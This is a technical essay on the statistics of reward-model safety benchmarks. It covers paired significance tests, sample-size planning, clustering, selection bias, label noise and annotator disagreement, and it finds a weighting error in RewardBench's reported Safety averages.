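Some reward-model benchmarks publish confidence intervals. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports Wilson intervals of about ±3 points from roughly 1,000 pairs per subject and concludes that its rankings are robust. That holds for models whose scores are far apart, but a narrow interval around each score isn't enough to establish the order of two models with close scores.

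Generative judges add another source of error. A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, but a chat model that writes out its reasoning may change its verdict when asked again. Miller suggests asking several times and averaging. In his example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and further repeats can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds.

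### Two rankers on the same pairs

Most readers want to know which of two rankers is better. When both have scored the same pairs, comparing their separate intervals wastes information, because a pair that is hard for one ranker is often hard for the other. Suppose ranker A gets 405 of 450 pairs right (90%) and ranker B gets 387 (86%), as follows:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
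| A right | 378 | 27 | 405 |
| A wrong | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Total | 387 | 63 | 450 |

The rankers agree on 414 pairs, which can't show that either is better. On the other 36, exactly one of them is right. If they were equally accurate overall, each of these disagreements would be like a coin toss, but A wins 27 and B only 9. McNemar's test measures how surprising such a split is. With $b$ and $c$ for the two kinds of disagreement, the version given in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is

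$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(18-1)^2}{36} = 8.0.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that two equally accurate rankers would produce it less than 5% of the time. In this example the probability is about 0.5%. When the rankers disagree on few pairs, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly, as the software package *evalci* (2026) does when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

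The same counts give a margin of error for the gap. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which is 1.3 points here, so A leads by 4.0 points with an interval from 1.4 to 6.6. Had the two scores come from separate samples of 450 pairs, the standard error would have been 2.2 points and the interval would have run from −0.2 to 8.2, so the lead could have been chance.

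The benefit depends on how much the rankers' mistakes overlap. If the accuracies stay at 90% and 86%, but A alone is right on 54 pairs and B alone on 36, then $\chi^2 = 17^2/90 = 3.2$, which is not significant. A table of accuracies doesn't distinguish these two cases, so benchmark papers should publish each ranker's result on every pair.

Even without those results, a reader can sometimes tell whether a lead is significant. If one ranker gets $g$ more pairs right than another, the lead is significant only when they disagree on fewer than $(g-1)^2/3.84$ pairs. The number of pairs they disagree on is at least $g$ and at most the total number of mistakes the two make.

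A lead of five pairs or fewer is therefore never significant, whatever the size of the test. In the results of Malik and colleagues, the three highest Safety scores among existing models on RewardBench 2 are 96.9%, 96.4% and 95.8%, or about 436, 434 and 431 items out of 450. The first and third are only five items apart, so none of the differences among the three is significant. The 43-item gap between the leading Skywork model and GPT-4.1 is significant no matter how many mistakes the two models share, because they make only 71 in total.

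Many gaps fall between these extremes. On RewardBench's Safety section, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 91.9% and ArmoRM 90.5%, a difference of about 10 pairs out of 740. That difference would be statistically significant only if the two models disagreed on at most 20 pairs. Skywork makes about 60 mistakes and ArmoRM about 70, so ArmoRM would have to get nearly all of the pairs that Skywork gets wrong wrong as well.

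### Planning the size of a test

A test's power is the chance that it finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. The usual target is 80%. To tell a ranker with 85% accuracy from one with 90% on separate samples, each ranker needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1275+0.09)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

pairs, where $\delta$ is the gap. If both rankers score the same pairs and disagree on a share $d$ of them, the requirement is

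$$n = \frac{7.85\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

With $d = 10\%$ this gives 306, and a slightly more careful formula gives 312, so about 310 shared pairs are enough. Separate samples would require about 1,360 labelled pairs in total. The table gives the requirement for other gaps, with the better ranker at 90%:

| Gap | Shared pairs, 5% disagreement | Shared pairs, 10% disagreement | Shared pairs, 15% disagreement | Separate samples, per ranker |
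|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 460 | 680 |
| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,300 | 1,770 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 2,940 | 3,840 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 11,770 | 14,750 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. At 10% disagreement, the smallest gap a comparison can reliably detect is about 4.1 points with RewardBench 2's 450 Safety items, 3.2 points with RewardBench's 740 pairs, and 8.5 points with a subset of 100 pairs. In a similar example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and he advises makers of new tests to include at least 1,000. Few safety benchmarks for rankers have that many independent prompts.

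Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the paired formula to real LLM leaderboards. Of 40 comparisons between five models on four benchmarks, 11 had too few questions to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. These included every comparison with a gap of up to 2 points and none with a gap above 5. Scoring the models on the same questions reduced the number needed by a median factor of 2.15. Even a significant result can still be weak evidence. In one comparison, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, which was significant by one version of McNemar's test ($p = 0.049$) but not by the exact version ($p = 0.054$). That comparison had only about half the questions needed for 80% power.

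Kotawala also describes a mistake users may make with several common calculators, which is to take the sample size reported for separate groups and adapt it to shared questions by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the models' results. In three of the five formulas and tools he checked, this gives half the correct number, because the starting number accounts for only one model's variance. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

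### Are 250 pairs enough?

Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) report that the ranking of models on their reward-model benchmark, *FormalRewardBench*, settles at around 250 pairs. The benchmark tests whether models can tell correct mathematical proofs, written for the proof-checking program Lean, from faulty attempts. They made 250 pairs, 50 for each of five kinds of fault, and plotted how the accuracy of selected models changed as they added pairs.

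The benchmark contains exactly 250 pairs, so the plot ends at the same point where the ranking is supposed to settle. A running average always approaches its final value, because each new pair changes it less than the one before. To test whether the ranking is stable, the team would have needed new pairs or repeated random samples from the existing ones. The plot also has no error bars.

The models also differ widely. When they compare two proofs directly and must choose correctly in both orders, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 59.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 45.7%, and one small mathematics model scores zero. Opus's 14-point lead over Sonnet on 250 pairs is significant even if the two disagree as often as their scores allow. Further down the table, three models score 32.4%, 32.1% and 32.0%, each with a margin of error of nearly 6 points. If the first and third of these disagreed on 20% of pairs,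 confirming a real gap of 0.4 points would take about 98,000 pairs.

The leading safety rankers are often as close as those three models, so 250 pairs would be far too few to put them in order. For two rankers near 90% accuracy that disagree on a tenth of the pairs, 250 pairs are enough to detect a gap of about 5.5 points, which could identify a poor ranker.

### Several pairs from one prompt

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Safety datasets often contain many pairs with the same prompt, and sometimes with the same response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, uses 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails drawn from only 4,617 prompts, almost ten per prompt. A ranker that underrates one careful answer about poisons will probably get several of the pairs that contain it wrong, so ten such pairs give less information about the ranker's accuracy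 than ten pairs on different subjects.

Let $m$ be the number of pairs per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between a ranker's results on two pairs with the same prompt. The variance of the accuracy then grows by a factor called the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If a test has 450 pairs, an average of 9.8 per prompt, and we assume $\rho$ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.76. The test is then only as precise as one with 163 independent pairs, and the margin at 90% accuracy grows from 2.8 to 4.6 points. RM-Bench's Safety part makes nine comparisons for each of its 441 prompts. At the same accuracy, the margin would be 0.9 points if all 3,969 comparisons were independent and 2.8 points if the nine results for a prompt always matched. The right value is probably between the two.

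Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems, many of which are variants of one template. The standard deviation of a model's score across samples was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. On a programming test where tasks share a software project, results within a project were much less correlated, with a typical $\rho$ of about 0.03. The correlation must therefore be estimated from data similar to the test's own.

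When the number of prompts is large, a clustered standard error deals with the problem. It adds to the ordinary variance a term for every two results from the same group:

$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}} = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{groups}}\ \sum_{i \neq j}(s_i-\bar s)(s_j-\bar s),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the ranker gets pair $i$ right and 0 if not, and $\bar s$ is its accuracy. On two reading tests with several questions per passage, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 and 1.10. The method becomes unreliable when there are few groups, as both Bowyer and colleagues and Qiu found. Qiu's remedy is to estimate $\rho$ from earlier results and widen the interval accordingly, which brought coverage on the concentrated tests back to between 93% and 98%.

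Clustering matters in a comparison when it affects the difference between the two rankers. A prompt that is equally hard for both adds nothing to that difference, but if one ranker's lead comes from a few subjects, the choice of subjects can decide which ranker wins. Kotawala found a 6.6-point gap between two neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The ordinary formula required 432 questions to confirm the gap. Allowing for clustering by subject raised the requirement to 13,621, more than the test contains. Safety rankers could be just as sensitive to the choice of subjects, since their accuracy on RMB varies so much between kinds of harm.

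### Many comparisons on one leaderboard

A leaderboard with 18 rankers allows 153 comparisons between two of them. If all 18 were equally accurate, about eight of these comparisons would come out significant at the 5% level by chance. The simplest way to limit such false positives is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 153 comparisons, the test set must be about 2.5 times as large, so the earlier example would need about 770 shared pairs instead of 310. In Kotawala's set of 40 comparisons, the correction raised the number with too few questions from 11 to 14.

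The correction is needed when someone looks through the leaderboard and then tests the most striking gap, but not when they chose the two rankers before seeing any scores.

### Reporting the best of many runs

Developers usually train rankers with different settings, save several checkpoints (copies of the model during training), and publish the one that scores highest. If they use the same test pairs to choose the ranker and to report its accuracy, the published score is too high on average, because the highest scorer is likely to be a ranker that happened to suit those pairs.

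The size of this bias can be estimated for a simple case. Suppose a developer has $K$ checkpoints that are all equally accurate, and any two disagree on a share $d$ of the pairs. Only the part of the sampling error that the checkpoints don't share can decide the winner. With a bell-curve approximation, the winner's score exceeds the true accuracy by

$$c_K \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

on average, where $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard bell curve (1.54 for 10 draws and 1.87 for 20). For 20 checkpoints with a true accuracy of 90%, 10% disagreement and 450 test pairs, the bias is 2.0 points. The developer would typically report 92%, and by the same approximation the whole Wilson interval would lie above the true accuracy about a fifth of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. With 10 checkpoints the bias is 1.6 points. A test of 50 pairs would triple it, to 5.9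 points for 20 checkpoints.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this bias on 14 public leaderboards for language models. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a test's tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full test. After scaling for the size of the sample, they found that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high, with the largest correction for a test with 50 tasks. To check the method, they chose winners on half of each test and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

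Small selection sets cause similar problems in automatic prompt-writing. In one experiment in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a program that chose instructions using only 16 test items overstated the improvement by 5.5 points, compared with 0.7 points with a larger set. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for first place.

The bias can also work against a new model. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) points out that an existing winner's score is inflated on the items used to select it, which makes it harder for a challenger to beat on those items. This protects against false claims of progress only if the developer chose the challenger in advance. If the challenger is the best of 20 attempts on those items, its score is inflated in the same way.

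Malik and colleagues report only the best run for each combination when they compare base models, and the best intermediate checkpoint when they use rankers to train chatbots. Two kinds of luck can affect such results. A lucky training seed may produce a ranker that really is better, which benefits anyone who downloads it but is weak evidence about the base model or the method. A ranker may also happen to suit the particular test pairs, an advantage that disappears when the pairs change. Developers can avoid this second kind of luck by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its accuracy on another. To compare base models or methods, they should also report the average over several seeds.

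### The number of training pairs

More test pairs give a more precise estimate of a ranker's accuracy, which can itself improve with more training pairs. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to conversations with images, measured this improvement by training rankers on random subsets of its preference data. With 5,000 pairs, the helpfulness ranker reached 82.2% accuracy, but the safety ranker reached only 54.5%, barely above chance. With 15,000 pairs, the safety ranker reached 79%. Even a test of 100 pairs would be enough to distinguish 54.5% from 79%, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the improvement.

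The paper attributes the slow start to the complexity of safety judgements. Another safety ranker may need quite a different number of pairs, since the number also depends on the base model and, as the Skywork and Tülu data showed, on which pairs the developer chooses.

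## What do wrong or disputed labels do to the score?

The margins of error in the previous section assume every label in the test is right. When some labels are wrong, a larger test doesn't help, because the score converges on the wrong value.

### Random errors

Suppose a ranker's true accuracy is $a$, and the two labels are the wrong way round in a random share $e$ of the test pairs (the flip rate). The ranker then gets credit in two situations. Either it orders the pair correctly and the label is right, or it orders the pair wrongly and the label is wrong too. Random flips hit its successes and its failures equally often, so

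$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, the score is $0.72 + 0.02$, or 74%. A perfect ranker scores $1-e$, here 80%, which is the ceiling. The gap between two rankers shrinks by the factor $1-2e$, so a true lead of 5 points becomes 3.

| Flip rate | Perfect ranker | Ranker with 90% true accuracy | A true 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90 | 5.0 |
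| 5% | 95 | 86 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 90 | 82 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 80 | 74 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 70 | 66 | 2.0 |

The smaller lead is also harder to detect. Flipped labels don't change how often two rankers disagree with each other, so if they disagree on a tenth of the pairs, the test needs about 860 shared pairs instead of 310.

Anyone who knows the flip rate $e$ can calculate the true accuracy $a$ with $a = (\text{measured} - e)/(1-2e)$, but the result is sensitive to $e$. A measured accuracy of 74% means a true accuracy of 84% if the flip rate is 15%, and 98% if it is 25%.

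A high score limits how many labels can be randomly wrong. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B agrees with 95.7% of the labels in RM-Bench's Safety part, so if the wrong labels there are random, they make up at most about 4%. This limit doesn't apply to errors that follow a pattern.

### Errors with a pattern

Let $c$ be the share of the wrongly labelled pairs that the ranker in fact orders correctly. It loses credit for these and gains credit for the other wrongly labelled pairs, which gives

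$$\text{measured accuracy} = a + e(1-2c).$$

Random flips are the special case $c = a$. If $c$ is below one half, the wrong labels raise the score above the true accuracy.

In a hypothetical test set of 100 pairs, each with a refusal and an answer, the refusal is better in 80 pairs and the label agrees. In the other 20, a careful answer is better, but the annotators assumed the refusal was always the safe choice and labelled it the winner. Ranker A picks the better response in 90% of each group. It agrees with 72 of the 80 correct labels and, through its mistakes, with 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so it scores 74%. Ranker B always prefers the refusal, so it scores 100%, 26 points more than A, although its true accuracy is only 80% and A's is 90%.

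A held-out test set does not protect against wrong labels if the same people, or the same rule, also labelled the training data. Training on such labels tends to produce a ranker like Ranker B. The *Game of Thrones* item in RewardBench 2 may be a small example of this problem. Labels that a program assigns by keyword are a more worrying example, because a ranker can learn the keywords.

### Agreement between annotators

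Measuring the flip rate directly would require knowing the right answers, but researchers can measure how often two people label a pair the same way. For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The Peking University group behind PKU-SafeRLHF found 61% agreement on harmlessness in its larger BeaverTails release.

Agreement is not the same as the score ceiling, though people often treat it that way. Two annotators can each make mistakes, while a ranker faces the mistakes of only one. If every annotator errs independently on a share $e$ of pairs, two of them agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Agreement of 63% then means a flip rate of 24.5% and a ceiling of 75.5%. This assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the opposite extreme, annotators are unanimous on 26% of the pairs and toss a coin on the rest.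 Agreement is again 63%, but now the ceiling is 63% as well. In general, for agreement $A$ between annotators from one pool,

$$A \;\leq\; \text{ceiling} \;\leq\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

For BeaverTails the range is 61% to 73.5%.

The ceiling of 60 to 70% that Lambert and colleagues suggest for older test sets is too low for the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, where trained rankers have scored about 75%. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on this half and tested them on 2,354 held-out pairs. The model built on Llama 3 8B reached 75.3%, and the one built on Mistral 7B reached 75.0%. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report that their safety reward model reached 74.7% on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

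These scores are close to the top of the range for HH-RLHF, which rankers could reach only if all pairs were equally hard. Real pairs surely vary in difficulty, so a more likely explanation is that the crowdworkers agreed with each other more than they agreed with Anthropic's researchers, and that the rankers learned habits the crowdworkers shared.

### Labels against principles

Buyl and colleagues compared the labels with 21 principles, including "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "reject cruelty". Neither dataset came with its own list, so they took the principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave. For every test pair and every principle, GPT-4o judged which response followed the principle better, or whether neither clearly did. They showed it each pair in both orders and excluded cases where the order changed the answer.

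A pair has a consensus if at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other. In HH-RLHF, the human label went against the consensus in 28.9% of these pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 14.4% for the annotators' overall preference and 14.0% for their safety preference. Principles favoured different responses in only 15 to 20% of all pairs, so conflicts between values can't be the main source of difficulty in these datasets.

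Buyl and colleagues call a label "arbitrary" if it contradicts the consensus of their 21 principles. That word is too strong, because the annotators never saw the principles, and a single principle is enough for a consensus if the other 20 favour neither response. A response can therefore win a pair just because it sounds less like professional advice. GPT-4o also made the judgements, and its errors count against the annotators. When GPT-4o itself chose the better response, it contradicted the consensus in less than 1% of cases, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3 on HH-RLHF. The paper rightly attributes this to GPT-4o agreeing with itself, which is an example of a patterned advantage.

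The flip formula can show whether the labels against the consensus behave like random errors. The Llama 3 reward model contradicted the HH-RLHF consensus in 21.8% of pairs, less often than the people whose labels it learned from. Treat the consensus as the truth for a moment. The model's true accuracy is then 78.2% and the flip rate 28.9%, so with random flips it should match

$$0.289 + (1 - 0.578) \times 0.782 = 0.62$$

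of the labels. It actually matched 75.3% of all test labels. Unless the consensus pairs were much harder than the others, the model must have reproduced many of the departures from the consensus, which it couldn't do if they were random. Either the annotators shared a standard that the 21 principles miss, or GPT-4o kept misjudging the same sort of pair.

For PKU-SafeRLHF, the same calculation predicts 76%. The model reached 78.8% (78.1% for Mistral), so the departures look closer to random there. The PKU models learned from an overall preference that combines helpfulness and safety, so the 78.8% doesn't measure safety alone.

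The conflicts, though rarer, show what the annotators cared about. On HH-RLHF, they most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They usually decided against helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech, though they didn't favor any principle every time. The Llama 3 reward model ordered 14% of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators, GPT-4o 35% and DeepSeek-V3 53%. A general chat model can therefore score badly on HH-RLHF because its priorities differ from the crowdworkers', even if it interprets the responses correctly.

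### Llama 2 and the strength of a preference

Some of the best evidence on close pairs is now historical. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators chose the better of two responses and also stated how much better it was. Touvron and colleagues then split the accuracy of their two reward models on the safety test set by that answer:

| Annotator's judgement | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
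|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Better | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| Slightly better | 65.7 | 63.8 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3 | 54.5 |
| All pairs | 64.5 | 62.8 |

The overall accuracy, 64.5%, is so close to the accuracies in the bottom rows that at most 24% of the pairs can have been in the top row. If Meta had kept only those pairs, the same model would have scored 94.3%. Anyone who builds a test can change the score by choosing which pairs to keep, without changing the ranker. Anthropic removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences from its data, and Meta removed every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

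The fall to 55.3% could come from unreliable labels on close pairs or from a ranker that is bad at fine distinctions. If labels alone were responsible, the ranker would have to be as good on these pairs as on the clearest ones, and the flip rate would have to be 44%, close to the 50% of random labels. Touvron and colleagues report that people agreed less on similar responses, so unreliable labels are at least part of the explanation. The accuracies can't separate the two causes, but a second set of human labels on the same pairs could.

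### Noise in the training labels

Wrong labels in the training data often do less harm than one might expect. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators would prefer the first response, and each label is flipped at random with probability $e < 1/2$. The first response then wins with probability $e + (1-2e)p$. This is above one half whenever $p$ is, so a model that fitted the noisy proportions exactly would still put the pair in the right order. But the flips weaken the signal, and at a flip rate of 20% a ranker needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2 = 2.8$ times as many pairs to learn equally well. A large model may also memorise wrong labels instead of averaging over them, and averaging doesn't remove errors that follow a pattern.

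Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Binary Preferences* with a ranker that learns both which response annotators preferred and how strongly. It estimates from the data how large a score gap goes with each level of preference. They trained it from Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2, whose pairs carry labels from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They corrupted labels either by moving them one level up or down ("shift") or by replacing them with any of the seven levels ("random").

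The second column below is calculated from these definitions, for pairs that began with a clear preference. The other columns give measured accuracy.

| Corrupted labels | Preferences reversed | RewardBench Safety | RewardBench average | RM-Bench Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89.7 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Shift, 25% | 0% | 89.2 | 82.8 | 88.2 |
| Shift, 50% | 0% | 89.5 | 82.9 | 91.9 |
| Shift, 75% | 0% | 85.0 | 80.8 | 87.8 |
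| Shift, 100% | 0% | 85.3 | 84.6 | 87.8 |
| Random, 25% | 11% | 88.5 | 80.4 | 83.9 |
| Random, 50% | 21% | 87.8 | 75.7 | 82.6 |
| Random, 75% | 32% | 74.3 | 72.2 | 81.5 |
| Random, 100% | 43% | 48.0 | 53.2 | 39.8 |

A shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses one, so the stable scores in those rows are not very surprising. Even with 75% of the labels replaced at random, 57% of the preferences are still correct, 32% are reversed, and the rest are ties. Correct and reversed preferences become equally common only when every label is random, and Safety accuracy then drops to about chance on RewardBench and below chance on RM-Bench.

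In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) flipped training labels and compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with their own ranker, also called PaTaRM, which writes out criteria and a judgement before it gives a score. The Bradley–Terry model's best RewardBench result declined steadily with 10 to 20% of the labels flipped and fell to chance at 50%.

At $e = 0.5$ the expression $e + (1-2e)p$ equals one half for every pair, so the labels contain no information and no method could learn the right order from them. The collapse is therefore not evidence of a weakness in Bradley–Terry training. PaTaRM's accuracy fell at first and then recovered, but the recovery must have come from something other than the labels. Jian and colleagues attribute part of it to PaTaRM's earlier supervised training. They also found that PaTaRM's best result was higher with 10 to 20% of labels flipped than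 with clean labels, and suggest that mild noise stops the model from relying on superficial cues. This finding would be interesting if it held up over several runs, but luck can easily inflate the best point on a training curve.

### Noise tests on PKU-SafeRLHF

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a ranker on safety data alone, which neither of the previous experiments did. Their ranker, however, predicts a label for each response on its own. They split the severity grades in PKU-SafeRLHF at the mean into high and low, then flipped some of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. They then trained a small network to predict the label from the internal representations of an existing reward model.

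The SelectiveRM method compares each training label with the model's predictions for texts of similar meaning and leaves out a fixed share of the labels, those that fit worst. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its mean squared error was 0.057, compared with 0.089 for ordinary training and 0.062 for the best of 15 rival methods. The gain also appeared with six language models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. SelectiveRM works best when the share it leaves out is close to the true share of wrong labels, which developers rarely know. It also assumes that a label that conflicts with those of similar texts is probably wrong, so the labels of an annotator who consistently reads one kind of request differently from the majority would look like noise.

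None of this translates into pairwise accuracy. A model may have a lower error on single responses mostly because it is better at separating clearly harmful responses from clearly harmless ones, which does little to help it rank two harmful responses or two harmless ones.

Pan and colleagues also estimated how noisy the public datasets are, using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that disagree with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. The HH-RLHF figure is probably high because Pan and colleagues seem to have labelled each response separately, as good if it won its comparison and bad if it lost. They list 321,600 samples for the dataset, about twice its number of comparisons. A mediocre response wins against a terrible one and loses against a good one, so nobody could predict its label from its text alone. The 39.0% can't be the rate of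 flipped preferences in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, because that rate would limit accuracy there to 61%, and rankers reach 75%. PKU-SafeRLHF has severity grades for single responses, so it avoids this problem, but its 1.4% is a poor guide to noise in its preference labels, on which people disagree much more.

### A clear signal or an easy test?

The ranker of Afsharrad and colleagues lost 8.6 points on RewardBench overall but only 1.9 on Safety when half the labels were replaced at random. They suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal, which survives the noise. An equally possible explanation is that the Safety test is easy, and their own results give this some support.

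With clean labels, the same Llama model and the same HelpSteer2 data, RewardBench Safety scores ranged from 68.9% to 89.7% depending on the loss function. That range is about eleven times the drop in score from randomising half the labels. The same ranker built on Mistral 7B got 70.8% with clean labels, less than the Llama version got with three quarters of its labels replaced. Label quality seems to affect this score less than the base model and the training method do.

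This fits what Ahrabian and colleagues found with HelpSteer2, where supervised fine-tuning of the base model added 20 points to its RewardBench Safety score. An instruction-tuned model can already tell a refusal from harmful instructions, so it needs the preference labels mainly to learn which of the two to prefer. A modest surplus of correct labels is enough for that, but fully random labels left the ranker at chance.

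RewardBench's Safety section tests little more than a preference for refusals, since always choosing the refusal already scores 66%. With 75% of the labels replaced, the ranker scores only 8 points higher than that. RM-Bench, where Safety scores held up even better, draws on the same collections of prompts.

A more informative experiment would train on the same noisy labels and test on close pairs, such as those in RMB or pairs of two unsafe responses. If safety preferences have a clear signal, accuracy should not drop much there either. The experiment would also need several runs per noise level. RM-Bench Safety rose from 87.3% to 91.9% when half the labels were shifted. Noise is unlikely to improve a ranker that much, so differences of four or five points in this table may be chance.

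### Mistakes and disagreements

Treating labels as either right or wrong, as we have so far, is too simple for many safety pairs. Buyl and colleagues give an HH-RLHF example in which a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. One response asks whether the user has considered how belief in God can be good for the friend. The other asks how the user wants to go about persuading them. The annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the first, while DeepSeek-V3 preferred the second. GPT-4o rated the first response better at avoiding harm and balancing both sides, and the second more helpful and obedient. Neither choice seems to be a mistake.

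Asking an annotator to label the same example twice, some weeks apart, helps to tell errors from sincere views. Someone who clicked the wrong button or missed the dangerous sentence in a long answer would correct the label on a second look, while someone who thinks adults should get frank answers about drugs would repeat it. However, a person can also misread a response the same way twice. Whether a label is an error also depends on the instructions. Anthropic let its crowdworkers use their own idea of harm, so apart from slips there is hardly a standard by which their labels could be wrong. Where a developer has a written policy, a label that breaks it is an error even if it reflects the annotator's sincere view.

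Datasets with one label per pair can't be used to make this distinction, which is the main reason to collect several labels and publish all of them. The reason usually given is that a majority vote reduces errors, and it does. If each annotator errs independently 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong on 10.4% of pairs and the majority of five on 5.8%, so the ceiling rises from 80% to about 90% and 94%.

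But if new pairs are easy to get and label errors are random, a fixed number of labels compares two rankers better when each pair is labeled once than when fewer pairs are labeled three times. For example, if one ranker has a true 5-point lead and the two disagree on 10% of pairs, labeling 450 pairs once gives an expected measured lead of 3.0 points, or 2.0 standard errors. Labeling 150 pairs three times raises the expected lead to 4.0 points, but that is only 1.5 standard errors.

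Collecting several labels per pair is worth the cost because they show how divided the annotators were, which a majority vote discards. A benchmark that publishes them can report accuracy separately for unanimous and divided pairs, much as Meta did with preference strength. Failures on unanimous pairs are a real problem, but a ranker that fails on a pair split three to two still agrees with two of the five annotators. The individual labels also provide a fairer target for the difference between the two responses' scores. If 60% of annotators prefer a response, a Bradley–Terry ranker should score it $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$ higher than the other. A difference of 5 would be too large, even though the ranking would count as correct.

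The score also depends on whose judgement counts. If 30% of annotators belong to a group that consistently finds a certain kind of joke threatening, majority voting will count that group's judgement as wrong on every such pair, and a ranker can reach 100% by ignoring it. Buyl and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this a tyranny of the majority, and other work that traces many disagreements to personal leanings rather than mistakes. They also want datasets to record annotators' reasons. Reasons would help when all the annotators make the same mistake, which is the one problem that extra labels can't solve. For example, if five annotators all mistake a polite tone for a safe answer, they will produce a unanimous wrong label.

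## Can a ranker score well for the wrong reason?

A high score can be misleading even if every label in the test is correct. In many safety tests the right response is usually a refusal, so a ranker that only looks for refusals gets most of the pairs right. Refusal is then a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label without measuring safety. Length and an apologetic tone can be shortcuts too.

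### The ranker that always prefers a refusal

Imagine a ranker that gives the higher score to whichever response is closer to a refusal, whatever the prompt. On RewardBench's Safety section, it gets all four subsets of harmful prompts right and all 250 pairs with harmless prompts wrong, so it scores

$$\frac{100+100+154+136}{740} = \frac{490}{740} \approx 66.2\%.$$

However, the Safety averages that Lambert and colleagues report don't follow from those sizes. ArmoRM scores 93.0%, 97.0%, 100.0% and 79.4% on the four harmful subsets and 87.2% on the harmless one. Weighted by those sizes, the average is 90.5%, but the paper reports 92.2%. Swapping the sizes of the two XSTest subsets, so that 250 pairs have harmful prompts and 154 have harmless ones, gives 92.2%. The same swap reproduces the reported average for all eight rankers whose Safety results the paper breaks down in its main text. The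 swap must be a mistake, because XSTest contains only 200 harmful prompts. Later listings give ArmoRM's average as 90.5%, so they seem to use the right sizes.

The always-refuse ranker would score 79.2% with the sizes swapped. The table shows how the mistake changes the scores of some real rankers. Every figure except the printed averages is calculated from the subset scores.

| Ranker | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Safety, sizes swapped (as printed) | Safety, correct sizes | Both kinds weighted equally |
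|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 100 | 0 | 79.2 | 66.2 | 50.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92.2 | 87.2 | 92.2 | 90.5 | 89.7 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.7 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 89.0 | 56.8 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 86.3 | 41.6 | 76.3 | 71.2 | 64.0 |
| UltraRM-13B | 39.2 | 94.8 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 67.0 |

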